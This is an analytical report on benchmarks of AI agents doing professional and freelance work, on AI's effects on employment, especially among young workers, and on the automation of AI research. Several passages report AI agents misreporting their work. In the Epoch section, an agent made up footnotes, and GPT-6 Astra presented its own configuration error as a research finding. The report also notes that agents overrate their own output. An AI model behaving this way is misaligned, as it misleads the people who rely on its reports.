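*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval, OpenAI's test of single professional tasks, with the Remote Labor Index, a test of complete freelance projects. Both tests score an AI model by the share of assignments on which human judges consider its work at least as good as a professional's. In February 2026, the best score was 74 percent on GDPval and about 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The best Remote Labor Index score has since risen to about 16 percent, so agents have improved quickly but still fail most of the projects.

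### Single tasks

To build GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards that the model must look up. The tasks take experts about seven hours on average. Judges compare a model's work with an expert's and either pick the better one or call it a tie.

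The 74 percent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent. It beat the experts more than twice as often as it lost to them. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been better still, since it came out well ahead of another version of GPT-5.2 in a variant of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But a win doesn't necessarily mean the work would satisfy a customer. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell whether the judges had considered what a customer would need or had gone by appearances.

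In a study that the research group MIT FutureTech published in March 2026, workers graded AI output on more than 3,000 tasks from their own occupations. They gave over 17,000 evaluations on an absolute nine-point scale, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient" and 9 meant "superior". By late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65 percent of tasks, but their chance of a 9 never rose above 50 percent (Fortune, 2026). In mid-2024, they had reached a 7 on about 50 percent of tasks that take a person three to four hours. If models keep improving at the same rate, they will do most text-based tasks sufficiently well 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029, and superior work will take several years longer.

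The study shows how much a success rate depends on the standard the graders set. Its scale measured how good the output was, but plenty of paid work, such as a routine quote for a customer, only has to be sufficient. Fortune therefore went too far in concluding that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires several steps, creativity or precision.

### Complete freelance projects

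Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used jobs that people had already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, bought most of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, paying an average of $41 for an old work sample. They discarded more than half of what they collected, which left 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the finished work a professional delivered.

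The projects include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. One required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of their features, and took a freelancer 60 hours. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours per project and charging a median of $200. A few big projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Three people review each of the agent's deliverables alongside the brief and the professional's work, then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

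When the index came out in October 2025, Manus did best of the six agents, with an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. The other five, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got between 0.8 and 2.1 percent. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, worth a total of $1,720 out of almost $144,000 for the whole set.

The judges agreed with each other 94 percent of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 3 percent of the projects would agree about as often, because both would reject nearly everything. The actual judges spent an average of only 11 minutes on each evaluation, so they could easily have missed flaws that a client would discover later. Mazeika and colleagues did recheck every deliverable that passed. They expected judges to disagree more as the agents' work became more complex.

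### How the agents failed

The judges wrote down their reasons, and the researchers sorted the problems into four groups. Some deliverables had more than one.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In some architecture projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. Other agents submitted childlike drawings made of basic shapes, or floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch.

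Many of these mistakes are obvious to anyone who opens the file. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that many of the failures happened because agents could not check and correct their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in work such as making sound effects, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

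The Remote Labor Index is harder to inspect than most tests because only 10 of its projects are public. Keeping the rest private prevents them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, part of its directory of benchmark reviews, labels the index "Not enough info".

### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, and the previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.2 percent. Human Progress, a website that reposted the Center's announcement, lists Fable 5 at 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.

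Some of the rise is due to better scaffolds. Brand and Burnham pointed out that agents in the original test had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. In July they had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it passed or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this reviewer because agents tend to overrate their own work.

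But better models probably account for most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the test's developers had extended the time limit and added software. In July, Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more per token.

At that price, an agent that fails most of the time may not be cheaper than a professional. If every attempt used the full $150, the 38 successes would cost about $950 each, compared with the professionals' average charge of $633. Most attempts probably cost less than the cap, but someone also has to check the 240 deliverables to find the 38 good ones.

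AI can't yet do that sorting reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human judges' overall pass rate of about 3 percent. But it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges passed 8.3 percent. A client who relied on it would have accepted 45 of the 240 projects, including at least 25 bad ones. The automated judge is still useful for tracking progress because it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

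A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 shows how an automated judge can make mistakes. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of the room. GPT-5.5's image looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed block without textures. To notice the problem, a judge has to open the model in the right program, and operating professional software is among current agents' weakest skills.

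When Fable 5 failed, its work was often closer to acceptable than that of earlier models. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety considered the result unprofessional. Longer projects were no more likely to fail than shorter ones, so METR's time horizons don't describe this kind of work well.

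### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Employers can judge better than outside raters whether a piece of work is good enough for them. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three pieces of work that Epoch had already done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one. The last column of the table gives the date by which Ho thought AI had an even chance of succeeding.

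| Task | Result | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Claude Code made a working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about survey results | Claude Opus 4.5's draft was readable but full of small errors | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

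Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Ho gave Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds. The new draft added the missing graphs and links, but it also had new problems, and Ho thought it would be easier to start from scratch. Publishing an article is the least demanding of the three tasks for a person, requiring about two hours of tedious copying, but the agents did worst on it. At one point, ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

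Agents have become better at operating software since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Ho's experience with the publishing task is probably out of date, although 40 minutes is still slow for copying footnotes.

Epoch's larger test, in October 2026, gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the planning of research projects. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 percent of the items on the graders' lists. A model would need to meet 100 percent to replace an employee on a task.

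Epoch dropped one task before calculating these scores because Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart that met the standard on the first try, which left little to test. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Epoch kept a harder design task. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a graphic that it no longer communicated anything clearly, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple chart. Removing tasks that models have mastered is sensible, but it makes the average score understate progress.

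In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, promising "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when Hong tested it that month. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not to the standard for employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any scaffold that lets a model decide when its work is finished.

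Fable 5.1 had scored 65 percent a month earlier. With so few tasks, some of Fable 5.2's 17-point lead could be chance.

### Why 65 percent is still a rejection

Suppose an agent prepares the wholesale firm's monthly accounts and meets 13 of the owner's 20 requirements, or 65 percent. The owner can't send the accounts to the bank until somebody fixes the other seven items. Since nobody knows in advance which seven are wrong, somebody also has to check all 20.

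The items an agent gets right may be the easy ones. In Epoch's test, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that a person could run. A single mistake can also make otherwise correct work unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens to answer with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, an error that would have made the report unusable to Epoch even if the rest had been flawless.

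The pⁿ formula for long work also applies to a checklist. In the table, n is 20 requirements and p, the chance of meeting each one, is the average score.

| Average score | Chance that all 20 items are right |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 65 to 82 percent hardly changes how often the owner can accept the accounts as they are, while going from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles it. Since failures tend to cluster, more of the work would be fully correct in practice than the table shows.

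Another test, made up of 91 knowledge-work tasks, had similar results. At least one model scores above 50 percent on 60 of the tasks, but the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solves only 3 percent, as The Decoder reported. Weaker models miss files or produce unusable output. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that only become apparent when several sources are combined. Fable 5 also costs over $31 per task, about 800 times as much as the cheapest model.

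Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected draft can still help, but a person has to check and fix it, which they suggest may be why AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores.

### Banking, law and other office work

Most of the Remote Labor Index is multimedia work, in which current models are relatively weak. Mercor's APEX-Agents test covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its 480 tasks take an expert about two hours on average, and experts deliberately made them hard for AI models. The agent has to find what it needs among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it, using a folder that also contains privacy laws from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30 percent. Brand and Burnham suspected that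 the agent would have scored higher with a simpler scaffold, because this one made it manage 79 tools.

Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations, including jobs in finance, law and manufacturing. None of the models in the initial test, which included Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, completed more than a quarter of the tasks, according to The College Fix. All of them scored zero on the hardest group of tasks. Newer models have come out since, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of the current best.

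The tests differ in their fields, in how much background the agent gets, and in whether a person or an AI model grades the result, so their scores don't show that agents are 74 percent of the way to automating one kind of work and 16 percent of the way to automating another. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, yet models did far worse on it than on GDPval.

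### What even complete projects leave out

Scale AI chose freelance work for the Remote Labor Index partly because self-contained projects give the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. A client who posts a job on Upwork has already separated it from the rest of the business, described it in writing and agreed to inspect the result. In other jobs, deciding what the project should be is a large part of the work. The index therefore leaves out many of the hand-offs that make it hard to automate one task at a time.

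Brand and Burnham make a similar criticism of GDPval and APEX-Agents. In both tests, as in the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and delivers once. It can't ask the client what a word like "modern" means or show a rough version before spending another ten hours on it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply all the relevant information and nothing else. None of the three tests requires the agent to keep in mind a company's policies or strategy, or what it told the same client last month.

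The Remote Labor Index also excludes whole categories of work, leaving 23 of Upwork's 64. It leaves out jobs that involve dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. It also omits search engine optimization, because the results take time to appear, and back-end programming, because judges can't easily look at it. Excluding conversations with clients probably biases the automation rate upward as an estimate for all remote work, while excluding much of programming, which agents do well, probably biases it downward.

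Brand and Burnham concluded that even near-perfect scores on these tests wouldn't mean AI could replace whole digital professions. They expected people to do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers had already begun to do.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to broad tests for a different reason. GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields to represent the economy, but firms use the most expensive models only where the work is valuable enough to justify the price. Kan and colleagues built their own benchmark around fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. This is a good way to find out where the best models will matter first, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to most jobs, which is the purpose of the broader tests.

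### Do rising scores answer the skeptics?

In January 2026, Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* summarized a press report on the Remote Labor Index. According to the report, the results challenged predictions that AI would soon replace large parts of the workforce. One agent's dashboard about happiness around the world looked adequate at first, but countries were missing and the legends had the wrong colors. The researchers blamed poor memory and weak visual understanding.

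This was a fair description of the agents of 2025, but it is now a poor reason to expect slow progress. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the number of successful projects rose from 6 to 38, and the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold. If the odds kept rising sevenfold every nine months, the automation rate would reach about 58 percent in April 2027 and 91 percent in January 2028. Two measurements with different scaffolds are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining projects may be harder. Still, a low score alone doesn't show that automation is far away, because the score may be rising quickly.

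The increase does much less to address doubts about whether a model that can complete projects can do a whole job. A model could complete all 240 projects without talking a client out of a bad idea, because the test includes no such conversations. Mollick (2026) made a related point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. The post called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. But that definition excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

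Mollick also found that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses had shifted from simple errors to problems that were harder to describe. This fits the finding that stronger models' failures are harder to notice, and it could make checking more expensive. Anyone can reject an 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes, but it takes a jeweler to see that the prongs on a ring are wrong. If an expert has to inspect every piece, a higher success rate will save the employer less than it seems to until the employer trusts the agent enough to skip some inspections.

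Mazeika and colleagues think an AI model that could do all current remote work would probably have skills general enough to do new kinds as well. Earlier machines such as the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living, couldn't do the new jobs those people moved into. Ho thinks the work left for people can keep shifting for surprisingly long before AI can do all current remote work. For example, if Claude gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for a podcast, the staff will still have to understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects AI to do large parts of the job sometime between 2027 and 2029, and to need a few more years to take over the rest.

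## What has happened to jobs whose tasks AI can already do?

Agents that fail most complete projects can't have replaced many whole jobs, and employment figures so far are consistent with that. But employment is only an indirect measure of automation. Automating tasks can lower prices and attract so many new customers that a firm hires more people. Firms also adjust slowly, often by not replacing workers who leave. And hiring tends to fall when interest rates rise, regardless of what AI can do.

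### When productivity doubles

Suppose a company employs 100 bookkeepers for 1,000 small firms, and AI lets each bookkeeper serve twice as many clients. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes all the savings on to clients, the price halves. The number of bookkeepers it needs then depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is ε, the company needs 100 × 2^(ε − 1) bookkeepers.

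| Elasticity of demand | Clients | Bookkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |

AI is equally good at bookkeeping in every row, so nobody could work out its abilities from the last column.

The result also depends on how much of the saving the company keeps. If it keeps half, the price falls by only a quarter, and it needs just 77 bookkeepers even with an elasticity of 1.5. That may be the more realistic case. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains, no significant fall in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment.

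### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would be better at the work within five years. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that US training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, up 55 percent since 2016, and they were using AI to sharpen images and look for abnormalities, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

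Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cited a study in which they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. By Amdahl's law, software that read every scan instantly would make them at most 1.6 times as productive, and growing demand for scans could easily absorb the extra capacity.

But radiology is a weaker example of a job surviving the automation of its main task than people often suggest. Most of the AI products on the market in 2025 detected only one condition or a few, so a radiologist still had to read the whole scan. Radiologists haven't yet had to compete with a machine that can do all of the reading, and it would be rash to assume from the last ten years that their jobs would be as secure if they did.

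### Call centers

Rising demand is less likely to save jobs in call centers. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is "a lump of calls to answer" and that people won't call more just because answering gets cheaper. That would put call centers near the top of the table. The financial incentive to automate is also large. The essay puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent.

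The decline in call center jobs has been small so far. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than a decade of growth and began in rich countries as AI chatbots were spreading. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The LessWrong essay attributes the slow pace of automation mostly to the technology, and mentions companies that dismissed call center staff and soon hired them back. Customers also strongly prefer talking to people.

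Yet contact center and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to a figure from the industry's association that The Straits Times reported in November 2026. The figure includes work other than answering calls, but AI may also be helping to move calls there. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article cites a precedent from research on eBay, where an early AI feature that translated listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. An American call center could therefore close because AI made it easier to hire people in Manila. US statistics would show the lost jobs even though people were still answering the calls.

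### Software development

Programming is among the work AI does best, so job losses should appear there early. In US payroll data from mid-2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late 2022 peak. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of computer programmers, a category for people who mainly write and test code, had fallen by more than a quarter in two years. The number of software developers, who also design systems and work out what users need, had hardly changed.

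Programmer jobs had been declining since the dot-com boom, long before AI could write useful code, so this is not a clear case of AI taking a task and leaving the job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, attributed the drop among young developers to several causes. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when borrowing became expensive. These employment figures also predate the agents of 2026, which can do far longer programming tasks.

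### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence across all occupations. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the middle score from Eloundou and colleagues.

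Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there was no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the others. This 19 percent gap is the study's headline figure, and about half of it is due to growth in the comparison group.

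The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, and it has come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising.

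Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the sample leans toward large firms and includes only firms that survived. Earlier versions of the study emphasized a different estimate, which adjusted for changes at each firm and showed a decline of 13 percent, later revised to 16 percent. Estimates of that kind have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing.

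### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, objected that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganized around it so quickly. The economists instead blamed the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they placed the turning point months before ChatGPT's release.

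Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that jobs exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and has little exposure to AI. But their data on interest rates didn't distinguish young workers from older ones. They also conceded that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the drop before 2024, because the decline became significant only that year once they adjusted for each firm's overall changes in employment.

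Interest rates are a good explanation for much of what happened in 2023, but not for why the gap kept widening between July 2025 and June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

But weak hiring can outlast high interest rates. St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which firms rarely dismiss anyone but create few vacancies. This hurts young people most because they need vacancies to start their careers. Another St. Louis Fed analysis, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, covers the seven states that are wholly or partly in the bank's district. It attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate there to changes in labor demand due to AI. The share of young people with a job nevertheless rose in those states, because of changes in how many were in the labor force.

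Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't helps separate AI's effects from economy-wide causes. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum did this in 2025 with résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. According to AI World's summary, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters may differ from other firms in many ways, including how much they over-hired during the pandemic, and the early date of the slowdown raises the same timing problem.

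AI does not seem to be shutting young people out of work altogether. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's household survey for June, July and August 2026 and found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to get a job as an analyst and works in a restaurant is employed, but not in an exposed occupation.

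### France, Denmark, Canada and Sweden

French data show that hiring can fall sharply without much effect on employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, an October 2026 article about research by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. But the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed.

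In a hypothetical exposed occupation with 1,000 young employees, firms used to hire 200 people a year and 200 left. With 28 percent fewer hires and 23 percent fewer departures, firms now hire 144 and 154 leave. Employment falls by only 1 percent a year, but getting hired is much harder. Fewer departures also mean fewer vacancies, so some of the drop in hiring may result from people staying in their jobs. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

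The most reassuring evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to government records of their earnings and hours. Most employers had introduced chatbots, workers said they were more productive, and many had new tasks related to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours when they compared changes over time between adopters and non-adopters, among both workers and workplaces. They could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

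This is good evidence that using a chatbot at work didn't reduce people's pay or hours in its first two years. It is weaker evidence about today, because Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, when agents could do much less. An average across employed workers can also miss people who weren't hired, although comparing workplaces should catch some of that.

Statistics Canada reported in November 2026 that it had no broad evidence of AI substantially reducing hiring. Youth hiring had also declined in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure. *The Weakest Link*, a report on Canada's youth labor market, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment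 to weak hiring, with layoffs still fairly low. If firms hire less even where AI has little to offer, reduced hiring in exposed American jobs isn't a distinctive sign of AI. Still, the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having increasing trouble finding work.

*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026), from Örebro University in Sweden, attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. Within AI-related fields, however, the researchers found that young people were faring worse while employment of older workers rose.

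### Why would young workers be affected first?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, suggest that young and experienced workers have fared differently because they have different kinds of knowledge. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which AI models have absorbed in large quantities. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge. In ADP's data, employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

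The explanation is plausible, but these results compare different occupations, so they don't show that a senior accountant is safe because of knowledge that a junior accountant lacks. Occupations that depend on codified knowledge also tend to require a degree, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that education could be a rival explanation or the channel through which AI has its effect.

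The age pattern also has a simpler explanation. A firm that wants fewer workers will usually stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, and the people it doesn't hire are mostly young. This would happen even if junior and senior workers had identical knowledge. It doesn't explain why young people did worse in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but it makes the lack of a gap among experienced workers weak evidence that AI can't do their work.

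Firms may also cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. A trainee often costs more than they produce in the first year, and the firm hopes to recover the money over the next five years. If its managers think AI will do the job in three years, hiring the trainee makes little sense, even if AI is useless at the job today.

### Will the losses spread?

One reading of this evidence is that automating many of a job's tasks doesn't automate the whole job. AI can do many of the tasks in exposed occupations, yet employment in those occupations has grown, experienced workers have kept their jobs, and Danish workers who use chatbots earn what they would have earned without them. The other reading is that displacement has begun with entry-level work and will spread to more senior work as AI improves.

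These readings conflict less than they seem to. Many entry-level jobs consist of well-defined tasks that somebody else assigns and checks, so automating those tasks comes closest to automating the whole job. When a junior analyst fills in spreadsheets for a manager, the manager does the parts of the work that are hard to automate. AI could plausibly replace some of these junior jobs while making the manager more productive. The main disagreement is about whether the manager's job will last. The evidence up to mid-2026 gives no sign that experienced workers are losing their jobs to AI on a large scale, but it can't show what will happen once agents can also plan and check the work.

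A gap that opens among workers aged 26 to 30 could be misleading, because people whom nobody hired at 23 will be missing from that group a few years later even if AI never takes over another task. A more telling sign would be experienced workers in exposed jobs losing their positions at a higher rate than their peers elsewhere, or taking longer to find new ones.

A recovery in hiring would help separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle. If vacancies rose across the economy and young people were hired into exposed occupations again, the low-hire, low-fire explanation would look right. If hiring recovered only in less exposed jobs, it would be hard to keep attributing the weak hiring in exposed occupations to the cycle.

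The effect of demand is harder to separate out, because a firm that adopts AI may grow and need more workers of every type, even as it needs fewer juniors per unit of output. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, try to separate these effects using data from 41 countries. Their model divides the change in a firm's demand for workers after it adopts AI into a firm-wide productivity effect and changes in the tasks left for each type of worker. If the tasks left for senior workers were shrinking too, growing demand could hide it for years, and headcounts would start to fall only when sales no longer grew fast enough to make up for the lost tasks.

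Records of the work itself would be better still. A call center can count how many calls came in, how many AI resolved without a person, and how many of those customers called back. If AI resolves a rising share of calls without customers calling back while staffing stays level, demand is sustaining the jobs. If that share stays low and staffing falls, the cause is more likely to be offshoring or a weak economy than AI.

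## Which parts of AI research has AI taken over?

By summer 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and handling a growing share of the routine work around experiments at OpenAI. People at both companies still decided what to work on and which results to believe. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which sell the models and have published only some of their detailed research records. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

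### A task list for AI research

O*NET is of little help here. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of that occupation's 15 tasks is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories:

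- deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering plans
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests, and keeping the hardware and released models working
- analyzing experiments, models and other people's work
- communicating findings, feedback and decisions

The tasks are much more specific than O*NET's. One task under "running", for example, is watching a training run, catching problems and getting the run back on course. Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each task.

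| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

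A model scores 4 on this rubric if it finds and fixes a fault in a training run after a one-line request, and 1 if a research manager consults it for ideas before choosing next year's projects.

Only a rating of 5 comes close to end-to-end automation, so an average rating could be misleading. If fifty tasks were rated 5 and the ten that set the direction were rated 1, the average would be 4.3, but every project would still need a person.

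Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and expects to have missed some tasks. It also doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. Some tasks may disappear. For example, AI agents might not need to write each other memos. AI could also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would be the wrong thing to track.

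### Writing code and fixing what breaks

AI has taken over these tasks in roughly the order researchers expected. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed AI researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two of them, whose timelines Epoch AI called extremely optimistic, predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Less than two years later, a good deal of the work at Anthropic was done in roughly this way.

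Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

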